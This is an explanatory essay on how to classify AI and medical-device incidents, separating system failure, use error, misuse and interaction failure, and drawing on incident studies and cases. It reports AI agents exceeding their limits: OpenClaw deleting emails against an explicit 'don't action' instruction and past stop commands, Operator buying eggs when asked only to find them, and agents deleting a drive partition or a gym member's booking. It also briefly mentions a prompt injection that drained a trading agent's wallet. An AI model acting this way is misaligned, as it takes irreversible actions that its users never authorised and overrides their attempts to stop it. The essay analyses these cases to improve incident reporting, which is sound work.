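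At the second step, the result was clearly not what the users expected. At the third, nothing suggests that they knowingly broke a rule, so this is neither misuse nor abnormal use. They apparently believed that a normal rhythm meant a healthy heart, which is a "mistake" in error terminology. The 2023 study's term for this, "contraindicated use", sounds more like defiance of a warning.

The fourth step is the hardest. A sentence in the labelling gives a buyer some chance to learn the limitation, but gives much less to someone with chest pain who is deciding whether to call an ambulance. The classification therefore depends on what the screen showed beside the words "normal sinus rhythm". If it showed a clear warning that the result did not rule out a heart attack, use error is a fair classification. If it did not, interaction failure is more accurate, because the user lacked a crucial fact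 when making the decision.

The misunderstanding was also foreseeable, at least after the first report. The classification does not show how much harm the device did. The monitor caused none of the heart attacks, and it cannot have worsened the outcome for the two people who sought care without delay.

### Use problems and recalls

A more recent study compares devices instead of individual reports. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. They collected the problem codes in MAUDE reports and assigned their own codes to manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries.

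| Problem reported for the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| Software | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Interface between person and device | 7 | 4 (57%) |

Among the 872 devices with no reported usage problem, the recall rate was 3.6%. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 3.33 for reported usage problems, meaning that at any given time, devices with these problems had about 3.3 times the recall rate of otherwise similar devices without them. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a very large one.

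This is some evidence that use problems are not purely the user's responsibility. A recall requires the manufacturer to correct or withdraw something, which would make little sense if the product had not contributed to the problem. But the study cannot show that use problems led to the recalls. A device with a usage code could have been recalled for a software fault, and popular devices probably attract more reports of every kind. The safety notices also announce corrective action, so they are partly linked to recalls by definition.

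Ren and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls". Usage codes appear for 12 recalled devices, software codes for 11 and output codes for 10, and one device can have all three. The interface code, which comes closest to interaction failure, has the highest recall rate in the table, but that rate is based on only seven devices and could easily be due to chance.

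### Applying the test to chatbots and image generators

A medical device has a narrow purpose and instructions for use. A chatbot or image generator has terms of use, which list what people may not do and rarely explain how to do anything well. For these products, the third step of the test does most of the work:

| Conduct | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Good-faith misunderstanding | A lawyer assumes that a chatbot looks up real cases and files its invented ones in court | Use error, with overreliance noted; the false output may also be a system failure |
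| Breach of terms without malice | A pupil gives a false age to get help with an essay | Misuse, if the pupil knew the rule |
| Malicious use | A fraudster imitates an executive's voice to order a bank transfer | Misuse, with malice recorded |

The condition in the middle row matters because few people read terms of use, and someone who breaks a rule without knowing it has not deliberately departed from it. The IEC's approach to warnings is a sensible guide to whether the user knew. A rule shown on screen at the relevant moment, in words the user could understand, is good evidence of a knowing breach, unlike a clause deep in a legal document.

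Malicious use is common in public incident databases. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Two coders trained on a tenth of the data, coded the rest separately and resolved every disagreement by discussion. They could give an incident as many types of failure as applied. They found failures related to use in 301 incidents, or 60%:

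| Type of use-related failure | Incidents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | Someone used AI to harm others, for example through fraud or sexual deepfakes |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | Someone used AI where others expected human work |
| Improper use | 23 | Someone used AI for work that needs professional skill or must meet industry standards, and did not properly check the output |
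| Contested use | 7 | It was unclear whether anyone had used AI |

Only "improper use" resembles a use error, and it appears in fewer than 5% of incidents, often alongside a technical failure. When false information from an AI system ended up in court, Li and colleagues recorded both that the system had made up the information and that the user had failed to check it, because the harm would not have happened without both.

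The 60% does not contradict the 7% in the device study, because mammography machines are of little use for fraud and the device study gave each report a single cause. Neither figure is a real-world rate. Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report sensational topics such as deepfakes, while people who secretly use AI at work have good reason to hide it.

Most of the harm fell on people who were not using the system. The largest group of harms, which includes impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness, affected someone other than the user in all but one case. When users were harmed, the most common cause was a false statement by the AI. An earlier study of 639 AI incidents of all kinds found that most harm fell on users, so the pattern of harm to non-users may be specific to generative AI.

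Definitions that centre on the user are hard to apply when the person who makes the error is not the user. An employee who transfers money because a cloned voice sounds like the boss has made an error, but not a use error, because the employee was not using the AI system. The user was the fraudster, who got the expected result. An incident form therefore needs separate fields for the user and the person harmed. Otherwise a coder may blame the victim for "trusting AI too much" and count the case as overreliance.

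### The misuse defence in court

How an incident is classified can become a legal argument. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and that its design was to blame.

In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI denied causing his death. It attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, and called his use unauthorised, unintended, unforeseeable and improper. It cited terms that require under-18s to have a parent's consent, prohibit use for self-harm and prohibit bypassing safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting a boy for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

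OpenAI's list combines several claims that the test treats separately. The terms support "unauthorised", which is a claim about the rules. Misuse also requires that he knew those rules and chose to break them, which the conversations might show if he deliberately worked around the safeguards. "Unforeseeable" is much harder to defend, because a company that prohibits a use has foreseen it, and OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to respond to people in this situation.

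Even a clear finding of misuse would not rule out a system failure. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If they failed in these conversations, a coder should also record a system failure, regardless of the terms the user had accepted. Legal liability depends on the law of negligence and defective products as well as on the cause.

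### How "use error" can hide bad design

The strongest criticism of this class is that it lets manufacturers stop investigating too soon. The term "use error" was supposed to avoid blaming the user, but manufacturers' statements in the 2023 study show that it can have the same effect as the old term, "user error". One manufacturer wrote that "the incident was a result of user error". Another wrote that the system "functioned as designed" and concluded that "This was a use error related event." Functioning as designed is no defence if the design led people to make the error.

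A manufacturer can accept that an incident was a use error and still look for a fix. In two reports, a manufacturer of radiotherapy planning software also said that its device had worked as designed, but added that "usability improvements will be considered to prevent similar use errors in the future". The other manufacturers may have made improvements without mentioning them, because the reports do not have to describe every follow-up.

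Infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs at a set rate, are a well-known example of the problem. In April 2010, the FDA launched an initiative to make them safer after about 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls in five years. The agency acknowledged that users had made some of the errors but traced many of the problems to flaws in design and engineering, which could also cause users to make errors. It asked manufacturers for more evidence about their designs, including tests under realistic conditions of use.

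One fault from that period, called "key bounce", made a pump register a single key press as two. A nurse who correctly entered 10 could find the pump set to 100. Anyone who saw only the final setting would conclude that the nurse had typed an extra zero. The bakery's clerk may also have typed the number correctly, so an investigator should check the record of key presses, or test the keyboard and the form, before calling an extra zero a slip.

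The label "use error" can also hide poor working conditions. *Incidence and root cause analysis of near‐miss events* (Seong, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 58 intensive care nurses at a South Korean hospital about near misses with five common devices. The study defines a use error as one that happens without a malfunction. Yet 41% of responses named frequent malfunctions and device errors as a contributing factor, and half of the nurses did so for infusion pumps. The most common factor was having too many patients (54%), and 38% of responses named chronic fatigue. These are the nurses' own recollections from one hospital, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. They still show that an event can meet a definition of use error while the people involved see a faulty device and an excessive workload as contributing factors.

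A coder can guard against this by recording why the error was possible. FDA's 2016 guidance offers a practical list of conditions to check:

- The device demands more strength, perception or thought than the user has.
- It works differently from what the user would expect.
- The surroundings affect the device in a way the user does not notice, or impair the user.
- The maker could have anticipated the use but did not consider it.
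- The maker did anticipate an inappropriate use and could have reduced the risk, but did nothing.

At least the second condition applies to the heart monitor. The fourth may apply to the clerk's extra zero if the form accepts any amount. If none of the conditions applies to an incident, the coder has a much better case for calling it a use error without citing the design as a cause.

### Acts that no design could prevent

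Defenders of the class reply that some conduct is beyond the maker's control. In an example from the Johner Institute, a hospital technician disables a ventilator's safety alarms to stop them going off, defeating a protection the maker provided. If investigators treated every such act as a design fault, makers would have to protect against anything a determined person might do, often by making the product worse for everyone else. A ventilator whose alarms nobody can silence would be hard to work with, and an image generator that refused to draw any face would be of little use to an illustrator.

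The argument is sound but narrower than it may seem. IEC notes that manufacturers must still consider controls outside the interface when use is abnormal. For an AI service, these include limiting new accounts, monitoring for fraud and suspending users who break the rules. A provider that received many complaints about an account and left it open could not reasonably say that further fraud from that account was beyond its control.

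A provider's control also depends on how it releases the model. It can suspend an account on its own service, but once it has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately and remove the safeguards. In the cases of sexual deepfakes where Li and colleagues could identify the tool, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. The developer could do little about a particular user after release, though it could decide beforehand what to train the model on and whether to publish it.

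Hindsight makes prevention look easier than it was. The FDA acknowledges that makers cannot anticipate many use errors until they watch people use the device in a simulation. A coder who claims that better design would have prevented an act should therefore name a specific change and show that it was practical when the maker released the product. A maker that claims better design would not have prevented the act should be able to show what it tested, with which users, and what it did about the errors it saw.

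## Testing for interaction failure

A coder should have positive evidence before classifying an incident as an interaction failure, as for the other two classes. If that evidence is missing and neither the system nor the user plainly did anything wrong, the coder should record "cause not established". If coders used interaction failure as the default instead, the class would include every case that nobody could explain, and its totals would mean very little.

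### The criteria

An incident counts as an interaction failure if it meets three conditions:

1. At the moment of failure, the person could not know, see, stop or undo something that mattered to the outcome.
2. A change to the interface or the handover, with the same model and the same user, would have prevented the harm or clearly reduced it.
3. Other competent users in the same position would probably have done the same.

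The handover covers the points where a person passes work to the system or takes it back, including the permissions they grant and any approval steps. For the first condition, the investigator asks four questions, shown here for the bakery's midnight payment:

| Ability | What to establish | The midnight payment |
|---|---|---|
| Know | Did the person have a fair chance to learn what the system could do and when? | Probably, since the clerk followed the manual |
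| See | Did the screen show what the system was doing or about to do? | No, it listed payments without amounts |
| Stop | Did a control exist, did it work, and was there time to use it? | No, there was no button to hold a payment |
| Undo | Could the person reverse the result? | Only by asking the supplier for a refund |

One missing ability is enough to classify an incident as an interaction failure if it affected the outcome. The answers must describe the moment of failure, so a log that the vendor's engineers can read the next morning doesn't count as something the clerk could see.

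Public databases rarely contain these answers. According to Wang and colleagues, neither the AIID nor AIAAIC records how autonomously an agent was running, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could reverse the outcome, or who was harmed. An organisation that keeps its own incident log could add these five fields with little effort.

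An investigator can sometimes test the second condition directly. Wang and colleagues propose evaluating agents by keeping the model and the task the same, varying the configuration, and asking whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone the failure. The same method works after an incident. The bakery could rerun the midnight payment in a test account, this time with the amounts on screen and a hold button, and see whether the clerk catches the misprint.

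This condition is easy to satisfy, because a screen that required someone to approve every action would in theory have prevented almost any incident. The investigator should therefore name a specific change that was practical at the time and show that the person could have used it. Approval steps often fail in practice. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can skip one, that the step can be missing for the one operation that matters, and that people can come to approve everything without looking. A clerk who has to click "OK" on 200 payments a night would probably approve the misprinted one too.

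An incident can meet the second condition and still involve a system failure. If the assistant misread $900 as $9,000, a better payment screen might have let the clerk catch the error. The misreading is still a system failure, and the poor screen is a second cause.

### The substitution test

The third condition comes from aviation. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, describes Neil Johnston's test for deciding whether to blame someone for an accident. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience, and asks whether the replacement, knowing only what people knew at the time, would have acted differently. If not, blaming the person only hides the faults in the system around them. Reason suggests also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made a similar error.

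In Reason's decision tree, the test comes after questions about sabotage, drugs and deliberate rule-breaking, just as the test for use error starts with a question about misuse. A Vietnam Airlines guide first applies Reason's "foresight test", which is used to check whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely. An example could be a user giving an AI agent full access to a live account while knowing that a safer option was available.

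Johnston's test was meant for judging blame, so using it to identify causes requires some care. If other users would have done the same, the individual user does not explain the incident, but the cause could still be something other than the interaction. For example, any clerk would have let the misread invoice through if nothing prompted them to look, but that incident is still mainly a system failure.

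Failing the test doesn't prove that the individual is the explanation either. Reason cites the technician whose faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. He fails the test because a properly trained technician would have done the job differently. But he was largely self-taught because he had never received adequate training or supervision, and the official inquiry found that the underlying problems lay with the system. In an AI incident, a coder would record this kind of neglect as the deployer's decision.

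For a consumer product, the peers are other ordinary customers, not engineers who know how the software works. An investigator can show a few peers the original screen without revealing the outcome. Suppose five comparable clerks all let the midnight payment through. If half of all such clerks would have caught it, the chance of all five missing it would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Even a small trial can be more convincing than an expert's opinion about what a reasonable user would have noticed.

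### The Carnegie Mellon study of 695 incidents

The most detailed evidence on these failures comes from the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They began with 3,754 records, 2,249 from AIAAIC and 1,505 from the AIID. To find incidents involving agents, they searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. The search missed some relevant incidents.

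They then checked each candidate against the news reports linked to it. They excluded 135 that did not involve a real, deployed agent, 52 that involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the harm arose outside the interaction, such as disputes over training data. That left 695. Their idea of an agent includes voice assistants and chatbots, because they treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

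To develop the categories, two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team revised the groups over more than 16 rounds and ended with 12 "failure modes". An incident could have several modes. Two coders separately classified a fifth of the incidents and mostly agreed.

The modes fall into three stages, adapted from Saleema Amershi and colleagues' 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction. Wang and colleagues also coded each incident as low autonomy, where the user takes part in every contribution the agent makes, or high autonomy, where the agent leads and the user only delegates, approves or observes.

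| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | Users don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what role it is playing | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 | 19 |
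| | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it taking effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
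| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't restore control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | Those affected can't undo the action, correct the result or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent moves away from its role or from what the user now wants | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
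| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users come to depend on the agent for support, judgment or tasks they once managed | 54 | 49 | 5 |

The counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 modes per incident. Most modes match one of the four abilities. Unclear role and provenance concern what people could know, while limited visibility and undetected failures concern what they could see. Insufficient control, late intervention and failed intervention concern whether they could stop the agent, and "no effective repair" concerns whether they could undo what it did. Boundary violation and the three modes in the last stage match less closely.

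Of the 695 incidents, 453 (65%) were low autonomy and 242 (35%) were high autonomy. All 12 modes appear at both levels, some in very different proportions. "No timely intervention" applies to 22% of high-autonomy incidents but only 1% of low-autonomy ones. Unclear provenance applies to 17% of high-autonomy incidents and 41% of low-autonomy ones. Boundary violations occur in 38% of incidents at each level.

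Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of these differences, because the databases contain only incidents that became public. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. But an obvious explanation for the first difference is that an agent can finish a deletion within seconds of starting it.

Their main finding is that autonomy changes the form a failure takes. At low autonomy, limited visibility usually means that someone missed a single event. For example, an Amazon Alexa in Portland recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee, and the couple found out only when the employee told them. At high autonomy, a whole series of actions can go unseen. In one case, an attacker planted instructions in a cryptocurrency trading agent's queue, and nobody saw them until about $106,200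 had left the wallet.

Repair changes in a similar way. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The provider could in principle fix that false statement, although a correction lasted only three days. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

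Wang and colleagues conclude that people still face failures when an agent has less autonomy, but in a different form. The data only partly support this. As the researchers acknowledge, they developed the failure modes from a collection in which two-thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy, so it is less surprising that they needed no new modes for the high-autonomy incidents. Their "high" band also groups users who approve a plan beforehand with users who see only a summary afterwards, although only the first group could have prevented a failure.

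### A case from each stage

In the first case, from the stage "during interaction", a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that can use websites, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen on Instacart, charging about $31 to his card. Wang and colleagues coded this as a boundary violation and note that an agent with permission only to report would have returned a list. The case therefore meets the second condition. It also meets the third, because almost anyone might have worded the request that way. But "find" does not mean "buy", so the agent also exceeded a clear request, and a coder should record a system failure too.

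The "when wrong" stage covers the case of an agent that kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her Mac mini. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

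An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once. Yue's inbox was so large that OpenClaw compressed the earlier conversation into a summary, a step called compaction. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails. Yue twice told it to stop, in different words, but could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini to end the processes.

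Three accounts of this incident suggest three different classes. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, calls it a malfunction. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" because she had become overconfident after the agent worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. Wang and colleagues coded it as an intervention or handoff failure.

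Each of these has some merit. Most people would expect an agent to keep a rule it had been following, so by that standard losing the instruction was a system failure, even though OpenClaw's documentation says that it summarises older conversation. The agent's own account doesn't settle the matter. It told Yue that it remembered the rule and had violated it, which is hard to reconcile with a summary that no longer contained the rule.

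The stop commands are better evidence of an interaction failure. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue OpenClaw already treated a plain "stop" as an order to abort. She had used other words, so the software probably passed them to the agent as ordinary messages. In a test version released shortly afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) added phrases such as "please stop" and "stop openclaw", and began accepting "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" with the exclamation marks. OpenClaw's help page now lists 20 English stop phrases, which work only when the phrase is the whole message. According to OpenClaw's documentation, other new messages steer the agent by default without aborting an action in progress, though users can change that setting.

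The new phrases changed the interface but not the model, which is the kind of change the second condition concerns. If the longer list covers Yue's commands, she would have lost fewer emails with it and the same model. She would still have lost the emails deleted before her first command. To prevent those deletions, she needed an approval step outside the conversation, where compaction could not remove it.

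The third condition is harder to judge. Someone watching their emails disappear would naturally type an urgent order in their own words, and other users had already complained of losing context to compaction. Some commenters thought it was a basic blunder to put such an important rule in the chat, but they already knew the outcome. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), the researcher Kate Crawford argues that if someone in Yue's position has problems with agents, everyone should be asking how to make agents trustworthy. Her argument is close to a substitution test, but it relies on only one person's experience.

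It is also unclear whether Yue could undo the damage. Wang and colleagues write that she irreversibly lost more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "tried to delete" them. People can usually recover emails from an archive, and often from the trash. On the available evidence, it is reasonable to code the lost instruction as a system failure and the stop commands as an interaction failure, with overreliance as a contributing factor.

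The last case, from the stage "over time", is less convincing as an interaction failure. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into lowering prices and giving away stock. It set prices to zero, bought a live fish and eventually went broke. Wang and colleagues coded this as behavioral drift, which showed up more in the accumulated results than in any one exchange. The case fits the interaction failure class if the people in charge had no running total of the losses. But if they watched the losses grow and let the agent continue, they were able to stop it, and the agent's departure from its profit goal is better described as a system failure.

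### Older research on automation

Researchers described many of these problems in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. One is mode confusion, in which a person acts as though a machine were in one mode when it is in another. For example, a pilot might enter an angle of descent while the autopilot is set to take a speed. Yue similarly thought the agent was only making suggestions when it had started to act on them.

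Automation surprise happens when a machine does something its operator didn't expect, often because the display didn't show clearly what the machine was doing or would do next. Wang and colleagues link both findings to limited visibility and undetected failures. They also cite Gary Klein and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that automation has to be observable and directable to be a good partner. These properties closely match "see" and "stop".

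Studies have found that even people whose job is to check automated recommendations come to overrely on them, accepting them without much scrutiny. Failures often go undetected this way. Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to the Australian government with invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, which an academic outside the firm noticed only after publication.

Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention that comes from watching a system that rarely fails. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge added that the better an automated system performs, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Wang and colleagues see the same pattern in their dependency mode. One example is a fatal Tesla crash after months of routine Autopilot use.

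These findings matter for the substitution test because if most people stop checking after months of good results, the maker could have predicted it, even when the user looks careless. The comparison has limits, since the older research mostly concerned trained operators of machines with fixed functions. People who use agents often have no training and give them open-ended tasks in ordinary language. A pilot can also recheck a confusing display, whereas an agent may have already deleted a user's files by the time the user notices a problem.

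### Are some of the modes really system failures?

Boundary violation is the largest of the 12 modes and the most doubtful. Wang and colleagues merged incidents in which users could not tell what the agent could access with incidents in which the agent did more than users had asked.

The first kind is often an interaction failure. Fortune (2026) warns that people can give OpenClaw more authority than they realise, because it decides for itself when to use its add-ons and how to combine them. Someone who grants it access to a calendar for one errand may be unable to see what else it can now do with that access.

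Many incidents of the second kind look more like system failures. An Asian student at MIT asked the image tool Playground AI to make her photograph more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She could see the result and did not have to use it. The fault was in the image the tool produced, and no change to the controls would have corrected it.

A coder can distinguish system failure from interaction failure by asking whether the agent had received a clear limit. If the agent exceeded a clear limit, the incident is at least partly a system failure. If the user had a limit in mind but never stated it, and the product didn't show how far the agent could go, interaction failure is the more accurate label.

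Sometimes the evidence needed to classify an incident is missing. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent published a post accusing him of prejudice. Wang and colleagues treat this as a boundary violation because the agent's task was to contribute code. But Willison (2026) notes that some readers doubted how autonomous the agent was, since its owner could easily have told it to write the post. If the owner did, the case is misuse. If the agent acted alone, the case may be a system failure, and also an interaction failure if the owner had no way to see what it published.

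Unclear provenance has the same problem as boundary violation. Wang and colleagues recorded it when ChatGPT invented articles and attributed them to The Guardian. Readers could not tell where the text came from, but the product had also made a false statement. Wang and colleagues' definition of interaction failure is broader than the one used here, so the 695 incidents are not a count of interaction failures in the narrower sense. If every boundary violation were purely a system failure, at least 434 incidents (62%) would still have some other mode, but many of those could also have a system failure behind them.

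### If every incident involves interaction

The broad definition of "interaction failure" can fairly be criticised for explaining nothing, on the grounds that every AI incident involves a person and a system. Of the 950 candidates in the Carnegie Mellon study, 763 involved a real agent and actual harm, and 695 of these (91%) counted as interaction failures. A category this broad does little to distinguish between incidents, though the 12 modes within it do more.

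The narrower criteria exclude much more, because a person's presence is not enough to satisfy them. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examines 150 incidents in AI products made of several connected parts. It places each one at the part where the failure began:

| Part of the product | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 38 |
| Generating text | 31 |
| Using tools | 29 |
| Coordinating the steps | 28 |
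| Connecting the parts | 24 |

In some of these incidents, one part of the software passed data to the next in a form it could not handle. A user may have been waiting for the answer, but a clearer screen or a stop button would not have fixed the mismatch. The scheme has no category for problems between people and the product, so it can't rule them out, but it does show that a failure can be adequately explained by what happened inside the software.

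The label "interaction failure" could also let everyone avoid responsibility. Ahmed reports that Crawford uses the term "accountability laundering" for companies that blame a failure on the algorithm, and companies could blame the interaction in the same way. Wang and colleagues argue that when the problem lies in what a person could see, stop or undo, whoever configured the system is partly responsible. A coder can record which change would have prevented the harm and who could have made it. In the bakery case, that is the vendor if the payment screen needed fixing, and the owner if the screen had a setting to show amounts that nobody switched on.

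### Whether "use error" already covers it

People who work with medical devices may object that the class is redundant, because a good investigation of a use error already looks at the design.

The reply is that the two terms describe different things. A use error is an act or omission, while an interaction failure is a cause. A report can therefore record both, either, or neither:

| | Interaction failure | No interaction failure |
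|---|---|---|
| **Use error** | A nurse silences a syringe pump's alarm and accidentally presses a neighbouring button that raises the dose, with no sign that anything is wrong | The clerk types an extra zero, and confirms it after a clear warning |
| **No use error** | Claude Cowork deletes family photographs while tidying a desktop, and the user can't see which files it is removing | The assistant misreads a clear invoice and pays ten times too much |

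Aviation offers a precedent. According to Reason, when British Airways analysed confidential reports from its pilots in the 1990s, it coded what the crew did separately from what influenced them. The codes for actions included slips and mistakes, while those for influences included training, commercial pressure, the weather and automation. The airline next aimed to establish causal links between the factors to explain why events happened.

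The objection still partly holds for ordinary devices. When a person acts at every step, a thorough use-error report with a separate code for the design contains nearly everything the label "interaction failure" would add. Some coders would also call the clerk's failure to stop the midnight payment a use error, because the IEC's definition includes omissions.

This argument is much weaker when the person harmed never used the system. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent was exploring a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. That member had made no error and had no screen to look at or button to press. Investigators can still ask who could stop or undo the action, even though "use error" does not describe anything the member did.

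Recording the act and the cause in separate fields also changes the fourth step of the test for use error. If the user had no fair chance to know, see, stop or undo what was happening, the coder can record an interaction failure as the cause and still record any slip or mistake as the act. The nurse's slip would then still count as a use error, and a search for interaction failures would also find the case.

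## Incidents with several causes: one label or many

Many of the incidents described so far had more than one cause. When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails, the agent had lost an instruction, she could not stop it from her phone, and she had come to trust it too much. Anyone who records a case like this has to decide how many causes to list and whether to rank one above the others.

### Three ways to record the causes

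Suppose the bakery's assistant misreads a clear $900 as $9,000. The payment screen shows no amounts, so the clerk can't catch the error. A month earlier, the owner had switched off an approval step to save time. The record could take any of these forms:

| Rule | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| A single main cause | System failure |
| A main cause with contributing factors | System failure; contributing: interaction failure, the owner's decision on approvals |
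| Every cause the evidence supports | System failure, interaction failure, the owner's decision, with no ranking |

A single label is the easiest to count, but here it leaves out the cause that is easiest to fix, since the owner could restore approvals the same day. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* treats AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm" as separate routes to unintended harm, and similarly warns that preventive measures aimed only at models could neglect the last two.

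A scheme that names a main cause, with or without contributing factors, needs a rule for choosing it. In the bakery incident, the owner's decision was the earliest cause, the misreading was the most direct, and the last missed chance to prevent the payment was at the screen. Each could be the main cause under a reasonable rule, so the scheme should state its rule before anyone starts coding incidents.

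Listing every cause avoids having to rank them, but the list needs a limit because each cause has earlier causes. For example, the vendor may have rushed the product out, and the owner may have been short of staff. A coder can limit the list by including a cause only if there is evidence that it was present and a specific change to it would have prevented or reduced the harm.

For most purposes, it is best to record every cause that passes this test and mark one as the main cause only when the rule clearly picks it out. An analyst can later reduce a full record to a single label, but can't recover causes that nobody wrote down.

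### How the rule changes the percentages

In their 2023 analysis of 266 medical device reports, David Lyell and colleagues gave each report one cause. Their figure of 7% for use problems therefore leaves out any report in which a user's act contributed less than another cause.

Wang and colleagues applied 1,142 labels to 695 incidents, or 1.64 each, so the same count gives two different percentages:

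| Failure mode | Incidents | Share of 695 incidents | Share of 1,142 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 261 | 38% | 23% |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 32% | 20% |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 22% | 13% |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 8% | 5% |

If Wang and colleagues had allowed only one mode per incident, the share for boundary violation could have been anywhere from 0% to 38%, depending on how often they chose another mode for the same incident. At least 248 incidents (36%) had a single mode, because the 447 extra labels can't belong to more than 447 incidents. The totals don't show which modes occurred together.

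In a made-up set of 100 incidents, 40 are purely system failures, 20 are purely use errors and 10 are purely interaction failures. Another 20 combine a system failure with an interaction failure, and the last 10 combine a use error with an interaction failure.

| Rule | System failure | Use error | Interaction failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, and coders prefer the system's fault or the user's act | 60% | 30% | 10% |
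| One label, and coders prefer the interaction | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Every cause, as a share of incidents | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Every cause, as a share of labels | 46% | 23% | 31% |

The share of interaction failures ranges from 10% to 40% for the same incidents, depending on the labeling rule. Someone comparing two databases with different rules could mistake this for a real difference between products.

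The share of incidents that involve a given cause is usually more informative than that cause's share of all labels. If coders look harder for interaction failures and so label more of them, system failures make up a smaller share of labels even though no system has improved. The most useful figures a database can publish are the numbers of incidents with each combination of causes, because readers can calculate most other figures from them.

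### Causes above the operator

Safety researchers have long argued that the actions of the last person to touch a system are only the most visible cause of an accident. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed for aviation, sorts causes into four levels. It follows the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up.

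| Level | What it covers | A bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by the person at the controls | The clerk approves a wrong amount |
| Preconditions | Fatigue, distraction, poor communication, the equipment | The clerk is alone with 200 invoices |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate oversight by managers | Nobody reviews the clerk's approvals |
| Organisational influences | Resources, procedures, the workplace climate | The owner has cut the night shift to one person |

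*An Investigation of Human Errors in Medication Adverse Event Improvement Priority* (Hsieh, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) applied HFACS to 25 medication errors from the Taiwan Patient-safety Reporting system. Nurses, pharmacists and human factors experts first identified the unsafe acts, then looked for the preconditions behind each act, and continued up to the organisation. They found causes at all four levels. This is partly because people who look for a cause at every level tend to find one. A coder should therefore require as much evidence for "poor workplace climate" as for a wrong keystroke.

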